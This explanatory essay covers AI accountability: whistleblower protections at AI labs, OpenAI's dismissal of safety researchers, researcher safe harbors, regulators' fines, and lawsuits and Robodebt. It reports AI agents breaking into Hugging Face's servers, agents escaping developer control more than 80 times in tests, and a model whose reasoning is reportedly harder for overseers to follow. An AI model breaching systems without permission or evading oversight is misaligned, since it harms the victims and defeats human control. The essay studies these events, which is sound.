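When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish and said that people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype, Fortune (2024) reported. Resigning can make a warning more credible because the speaker gives something up, but the speaker can then no longer see what the company does next. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of New York's City Council then asked him to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

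### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman apologised, saying that he had not known about the threat to employees' shares and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Altman's statement that the company never took back shares may well be true, but the terms could still have done harm, because the threat could silence people without being carried out.

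Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over publication. OpenAI did not provide Fortune with a comment.

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted 13 signatories and objected that they offered few details. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, but the confidentiality agreements may have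 prevented the signatories from saying more.

### What the law protects

California's frontier AI act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, includes whistleblower rules, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (January 2026) described federal proposals as stalled.

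| | California's act | EU law | The federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees of frontier developers | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| Who may receive a report | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | The employer or a regulator, and in some cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company |
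| Dangerous but legal conduct | Only catastrophic risks, and only for some employees | Mostly not covered | Covered if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

California's act bans contracts and policies that stop employees from making protected reports, as Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) explains. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and a court can award legal fees to an employee who wins a case, according to the California Legislature.

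The act offers weaker protection when conduct is dangerous but breaks no law. Any employee can report a violation of the act, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and notes that it is unclear who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may therefore not know whether the law protects her. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* argues that such limits could discourage employees with reasonable concerns from speaking up.

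Employees who report to the authorities must also have "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists. The law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer a "good faith" standard, which requires only sincerity, but the act uses that standard only for the anonymous internal channel, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. The stricter standard protects companies from careless accusations, but it is hard to meet for an employee who has seen only part of a system, and companies often divide up work and information. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the act places a heavy burden on employees, but that the state could fix much of this by the way it interprets the law.

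None of these rules would help the engineer at the hiring-software firm much. Her employer doesn't build frontier models, and discrimination against jobseekers is not a catastrophic risk under the act. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the software broke discrimination law, but not if she only believed it was unreliable. In the EU, she could not yet report a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules, because they have been postponed. An official who exposed a secret government system would have even less protection, because the EU directive does not cover classified information.

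### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a report that the company's limits on METR's review had left METR with data on only one week of the operation.

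OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies. The investigation reportedly began after an article on 1 September about Astra, a new model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to follow. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI had another reason to worry about leaks, because a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms had been arrested weeks before the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers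 in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of the Astra article. Each gave a different account of the reason for their dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI had objected, verbally and without details, to "the way I communicated with METR", and replied that talking to METR was the job.
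- Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni blamed the dismissals on putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. The three researchers' joint letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders cannot tell which side is right. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and some of the messages may no longer exist. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who worry about security often use them for innocent conversations. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in employees who criticized it less. Testing this would require comparing how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff, and OpenAI holds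 those records.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. OpenAI's official reason was a leak, which he disputed. According to the blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he said the company had told him it would have given him only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. If his account is accurate, a genuine breach of the rules and retaliation can both contribute to one dismissal.

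California's act might not have protected the three even if they had been warning about a catastrophic danger, because it does not list outside evaluators or researchers as recipients of protected reports. They might have a better claim if OpenAI had punished them for warning managers. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Such a case could also force OpenAI to produce its records.

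Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter also described warnings employees gave before the Hugging Face break-in. Two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress in August. The employees had used every internal channel open to them, but lawmakers learned of the warnings from a newspaper.

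### Testing without permission

Outside researchers don't risk losing a job at the company, but they need access to its products. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards or collecting its answers automatically, which are also the obvious ways to test it. Companies have a good reason for these terms, since a researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like a criminal doing the same. But a company can also use the terms as grounds for closing a critic's account.

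*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualifies for this protection. Without the reviewers, a company could judge good faith for itself and exclude the people most likely to embarrass it.

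American researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious jobseekers, which would break the websites' terms. They went to court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking the terms this way would not be a crime under the main computer hacking law. The websites could still delete the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers studying a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or to children, have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its security or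 trade secrets, but the regulator decides. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These rights do not extend to private hiring software.

Companies can also make criticism expensive through the courts. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform, alleging that the group had collected data unlawfully and driven away advertisers. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was mainly trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits during its legal fight with Musk. One of them, Encode, which had supported California's act, said OpenAI demanded its private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its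 critics. That is a fair question in a lawsuit against Musk, but a small nonprofit still has to pay a lawyer to respond to the subpoena.

Governments can also pressure critics. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It accused the five of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. A researcher who needs to enter the United States might reasonably avoid work that could lead to a similar ban.

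### Who pays for AI research

Companies can also influence independent research gradually, by funding it. This possibility came up in most of Wei and colleagues' interviews. Birhane and colleagues describe joint grants, industry-sponsored doctorates, and dual posts in which academics draw a company salary but publish under a university's name. Technology companies sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. Many researchers also depend on companies for computing power. According to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, industry models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021.

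*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, counted some of these ties. They searched the CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto, and could determine how 83 were funded. Of those, 48 (58%) had received grants or similar awards from large technology companies. The share among all 135 could be from 36% to 74%, depending on the 52 whose funding was unclear. When the Abdallas also counted past jobs, internships and dual posts among professors who wrote about AI ethics, 32 of 33 had some financial tie. These figures come from four elite universities, which probably attract more company money than most. They also do not show that anyone changed a finding.

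Researchers who accept company funding reply that it does not by itself bias results, and good examples support them. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that facial analysis software from Microsoft and two other companies made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Birhane and colleagues presented their criticism of industry influence at one of the conferences they criticise for taking industry sponsorship. Refusing company money would also leave many academics unable to study large models.

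In 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She says Google then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation and that the paper had ignored relevant research.

Medicine has better evidence on whether funding affects research conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The sponsored studies did about as well on standard checks of their methods, so the difference may come from which questions companies ask and which results they publish. If AI research works similarly, checking each paper for errors would miss most of the funders' influence.

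Funding may also affect what campaigners ask for. San Francisco Public Press quotes a critic's complaint that lawmakers had "winnowed down" California's whistleblower protections to certain employees and threats. It also reports that other safety organisations, some funded directly by AI firms, urged states to be cautious about requiring too much transparency, because the rules could create competitive barriers for leading developers. These groups may have reached that view independently, and companies may prefer to fund groups that already agree with them.

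## Regulators, courts and compensation for those harmed

Evidence from a whistleblower or an outside researcher helps the people an AI system has harmed only if a regulator or court acts on it. A regulator can fine the company, but the money usually goes to the government. A court can award compensation or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. An applicant rejected by a warehouse's AI system might prefer a simpler remedy, such as having a person read her application.

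### From a rejection to a remedy

| Step | What the applicant needs | Why her claim may end here |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that software scored her | The rejection letter doesn't mention it |
| Complaint | A regulator that will investigate, or a right to sue | The law gives her neither |
| Evidence | Other applicants' scores, sorted by sex | The employer and the developer hold the records |
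| Proof | A link between the software's fault and her rejection | The employer might have rejected her anyway |
| Remedy | An outcome worth the cost of the case | The lawyer costs more than she could win |

One American applicant got past the first step by applying twice. iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online, rejected her, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 to settle the EEOC's case on behalf of more than 200 applicants, an average of less than $2,000 each.

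The experiment worked because the software had a fixed age limit. It would probably not reveal software that takes a few points off women's scores, because such a bias only shows up across many applicants. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that Galina Meister, a software developer twice rejected by a German company, had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or why. But the judges added that a national court could treat a company's refusal to explain as one sign of discrimination.

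Many people harmed by AI have claims too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. If software wrongly rejects an applicant who had a one in 20 chance of getting a warehouse job, and the job would have left her $6,000 better off, her expected loss is $300. No lawyer would take a case that costs $30,000 to bring for that. If the same software wrongly rejected 10,000 people like her, their combined loss would be $3 million, which is why group lawsuits and regulators matter so much for small claims. Companies rarely have this problem. Anthropic, for example, could afford to sue the Pentagon.

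Small claims can succeed when the procedure is cheap and the customer has the evidence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him wrong advice about bereavement fares. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of that advice. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

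### When a fine deters

A fine gives a company that cares only about money a reason to obey when:

**chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule**

Suppose the warehouse is in New York and saves $20,000 a year by skipping its required bias audit. The city can fine it $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A 1% chance of being caught seems a fair guess because the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. If the city counts one violation for every day of the year, the expected penalty is between $1,825 and $5,475, so the warehouse still saves money by skipping the audit. If the city counts only one day, the warehouse would save money even if it were certain to be caught.

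Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for breaking most rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned uses of AI, the maximum rises to €35 million or 7%. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts instead. The gains in the table below are invented.

| Company | Gain from breaking the rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 1% chance | Chance needed to deter |
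|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York warehouse, $500 a day | $20,000 | $182,500 | $1,825 | 11% |
| New York warehouse, $1,500 a day | $20,000 | $547,500 | $5,475 | 4% |
| EU employer with €200 million turnover | €300,000 | €15 million | €150,000 | 2% |
| EU model developer with €20 billion turnover | €50 million | €600 million | €6 million | 8% |

The European fines are far larger, but if the chance of being fined is 1%, none of the four companies has a financial reason to obey. Tying fines to turnover doesn't solve this for the biggest developers, because the profit from releasing a model a month early also grows with the company. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine, and some companies don't pay. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, has resisted paying more than €90 million in fines from European data protection authorities.

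The chance of being caught also varies greatly with the type of harm. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its servers, but a woman whose score is six points too low doesn't know about the error. Most companies also care about their reputation and obey many rules they could profitably break, so the condition is better for identifying weak penalties than for predicting who will break the law.

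### What European regulators can do now

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office shares enforcement of the AI Act with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the rules now in force include the bans on manipulative systems and some kinds of social scoring (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents.

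These powers do little to help the warehouse applicant, because the Act's rules on hiring software will not apply until December 2027. National regulators will then do most of the enforcing, and many are not ready. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. Anyone can already complain to the AI Office about a general-purpose model, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation.

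The AI Office is also small for its task. The unit responsible for evaluating frontier models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

### Explanation and compensation in EU law

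Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The applicant would learn that 70 was the cut-off and that nobody read her application, but not how women scored on average. She probably can't use the right yet, because it depends on the postponed high-risk rules.

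Data protection law already gives her something similar if the decision was fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled for an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency had to explain in understandable terms which personal data it had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, and if the agency claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to see the information and decide.

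In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make compensation easier to get. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the Act mostly sets rules for how companies behave, and doesn't say who must compensate people harmed when companies break them.

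A new product liability directive partly fills the gap. It treats software as a product and, according to LexisNexis, covers products first sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. If an AI system tells a diabetic patient to take too much insulin, the patient can claim compensation without showing that the developer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that such claims have long failed because manufacturers know far more about their products than the people they injure.

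The directive eases this in two ways. A patient with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence, and if the developer disobeys, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The directive also deals with the problem of many hands. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the maker of a faulty component can be liable alongside the product's maker, an importer can be liable for goods made outside the EU, and a company that substantially changes a product counts as its manufacturer.

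The directive covers death, injury, damaged property, destroyed data and, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside a business, and it gives no claim for discrimination or purely financial loss. So the directive will help the patient, but the jobseeker must rely on national discrimination law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with the bank JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

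### American lawsuits

American law on AI harm consists mostly of older laws about discrimination, consumer deception and negligence. These older laws would matter even more if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm caused by chatbots.

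Discrimination suits have changed some systems. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat using a government housing voucher. Software from SafeRent gave her 324 points when the landlord required 443, even though the voucher would have covered much of the rent. She and others sued, arguing that the score put Black and Hispanic tenants at a disadvantage. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, nearly half of it for lawyers, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had checked the score. This restriction probably matters more than the money, because it also helps people who never knew that software had scored them. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million over similar claims about its lending model, and agreed to test its models for unfairness. Both companies denied breaking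 the law.

A case against the hiring-software company Workday could settle who is liable when a hiring tool produces biased scores. Derek Mobley says that Workday's tools led employers to reject him from more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disability. Workday denies discriminating. In 2024 a federal judge let him proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which would make the developer itself liable for discrimination. In 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim.

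Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. LASST sued on its own behalf, though Duball calls the case a class action. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. Instead of damages, it seeks an injunction that would stop the company, and any agents it builds, from entering computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

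Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. Because Hugging Face is not a plaintiff, LASST has to show that the break-in injured LASST itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The claim is not hopeless, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but a case is awkward to bring when the obvious victim does not sue.

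A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". This removes the defence that Air Canada tried, but LASST still has to prove everything else. The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST argues that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, notes that OpenAI had run the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk cyber activity, which is good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of knowledge.

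State attorneys general can sue without proving that they were injured. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with little more than public material and redacted messages. If a state government has this much trouble getting records, a jobseeker acting alone has little chance of getting them.

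Bonta is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each loss of control, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, a trivial sum for the company. If it counted each misled Californian, and a million people had been misled, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

OpenAI says California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack singles it out for a problem that every major developer faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Other developers have had incidents, but none that is publicly known was as large as this attack, which involved hundreds of agents over two and a half days. Florida's attorney general, a Republican, has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, so the pressure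 doesn't come from only one party.

### Capture through enforcement discretion

No regulator can pursue every breach, so someone has to choose which cases to bring. Whoever influences that choice can weaken a law without changing its text. This kind of capture is hard to prove because a case that nobody opens leaves no drafts to compare, as rewriting a law does, and because an honest official short of staff would also drop cases.

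The simplest way to weaken a regulator is to cut its budget and staff. In February 2025, during Elon Musk's campaign to cut the federal workforce, the American road safety agency lost about 30 of its roughly 800 staff, including several from its small team on automated driving. The agency was investigating driving software made by Tesla, Musk's own company. Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, but the cuts fell on recent recruits across the government, which could explain the losses on the automated driving team, since it was new. Tesla also still faced scrutiny after the cuts, as the agency opened another investigation that October covering almost 2.9 million of its cars.

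An official's recent job at a company, or hope of getting one there, can also influence enforcement. In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of its three data protection commissioners. The Irish commission supervises Meta for the whole EU, including its use of people's posts to train AI. People who complain about Meta have reason to want someone else to decide their cases, though Sweeney may know better than most where to look for violations, and her previous job is not evidence that she has dropped a case.

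Companies sometimes try to stop governments from creating a regulator. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. This is direct commercial pressure, but Trump already opposed new AI rules, so the call may have changed nothing.

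Political instructions are easier to document because governments sometimes publish them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Federal Trade Commission to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation. In December the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews. The commission said it was acting in response to the plan, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the Rytr case in 2024 and might have cancelled the order anyway.

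American law has long banned hiring methods that put one race or sex at a disadvantage without a good business reason, even if the employer meant no harm. Most claims about biased software rely on this rule because it doesn't require proof of intent. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority, and the EEOC told its offices to close by the end of September any cases that relied on this rule alone.

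Congress wrote that ban into statute in 1991 and the president can't repeal it, so the order deliberately moved enforcement away from a publicly stated purpose. Whether this was capture by the state depends on whose interest it served. Trump argued that the rule pushes employers to hire by race, and many voters share that view of the public interest. In Bovens's terms, the order is defensible from a democratic perspective but much less so from a constitutional one, because Congress could have changed the law and had not. People whose cases the EEOC closed could still sue, but they would have to pay for a lawyer and find the evidence themselves.

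## Governments as users of AI

Government watchdogs are weakest when the AI they must check belongs to the government. If a ministry ran the warehouse, a fine would only move money between public accounts. The cabinet that oversees the ministry might also choose the head of the equality regulator, set the regulator's budget and employ the lawyers who decide whether the hiring software is legal.

Governments also have powers that private deployers lack, such as a benefits office's power to declare someone a debtor and take their tax refund. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court made American agencies more dependent on the president by overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies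 from dismissal.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It was simple automation, with no machine learning. Australia pays benefits every fortnight according to what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds a figure for the whole year. The system worked as follows:

1. Take a person's annual wages from the tax office.
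2. Divide by 26 to get an average fortnightly wage.
3. Compare the average with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Ask the person to explain any difference.
5. If the person can't disprove it, demand repayment.

Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

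| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $0 |
| Wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | $50 | None claimed |
| False debt | $450 × 13 = $5,850 | $0 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system would demand $5,850. A 10% penalty for failing to respond would raise this to $6,435.

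*Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) explains that averaging works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, while about half of Australia's casual workers have variable pay. Before Robodebt, officials checked each discrepancy and gathered records from employers. Robodebt left that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from 2010. Cases rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 the following year.

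The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A class action settled in 2020 for about A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation for roughly 400,000 people, or about A$280 each before legal costs. Two mothers told a later Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, that their sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

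### The advice that officials ignored

The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a Social Services lawyer's warning in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The same year, Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff had calculated by hand.

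Social Services officials repeated the objection in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from a draft briefing for the minister. In March a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a document stating that the way officials assessed income would not change.

The Royal Commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, later prime minister, had failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct, but found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had corruptly misled Social Services staff while the departments were preparing the cabinet proposal.

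### How the departments handled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal government, opened an inquiry on 10 January 2017. The Royal Commission called what followed a chronology of how two departments "acted to deceive" that office:

1. On 16 January, Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff but did not mention the 2014 advice.
2. Social Services then asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for a new opinion. The new one defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found it wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer.
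3. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice. Social Services sent the new opinion and withheld the old one.
4. The Ombudsman's staff asked again after seeing a 2015 document that mentioned a change in the law. On 1 March, Social Services sent both opinions, with a false explanation that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns.

InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the Ombudsman's report in April left out questions about legality that had been in a draft. It also included a letter in which the head of Social Services gave an assurance that the scheme was lawful. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt. The Royal Commission concluded that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to the Canberra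 Times.

In early 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a second report, with a section on legality. The head of Human Services, Renee Leon, objected that the section might influence a court case and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised Leon that the person suing had good prospects of winning, but she did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman, who was about to publish the report. The Royal Commission found her statements misleading, though it did not find that she had acted in bad faith when she later settled the case.

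The Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not hear admissions they had made to the commission. The commission had declined to investigate in 2024 and reconsidered only after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest.

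Few accusations of capture are this well supported. Australian social security law provides a standard for judging the public interest, the Ombudsman's reports helped an unlawful scheme continue, and officials deliberately misled the office. The evidence is weakest on causation, because the Ombudsman had both legal opinions before publishing in 2017. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, testified that he had doubted the scheme's lawfulness and should have referred the question to a tribunal. In *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, the legal scholar Matthew Groves (2025) argues that the office deserved strong criticism, but asks whether its silence on legality was a mistake it was entitled to make. Although an ombudsman is not a court, the report could have stated plainly that the scheme's legality was unsettled.

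### The tribunal, the court and the election

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal, which avoided a ruling from a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department recalculated the debt in that case but kept averaging other recipients' income. Carney made several more rulings like it that year, and in September the government did not renew his appointment. The timing raises a suspicion of retaliation but does not prove it.

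The department found it harder to avoid a ruling in the Federal Court. When a former student named Masterton sued in February 2019, the department cut her debt of more than A$3,700 to zero, so the judge had nothing to decide. It also cut Deanna Amato's debt from about A$3,200 to A$1.48 after officials asked her employers for records. Amato's case continued because the government had taken her tax refund and refused to pay interest on it. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone.

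The court decision against Australia's Robodebt scheme came five years after the first legal warning and more than three years after the automated system started. Court review worked only because Victoria Legal Aid provided free lawyers and their client had a dispute the government hadn't fully settled. The Royal Commission began only after voters changed the government in 2022.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

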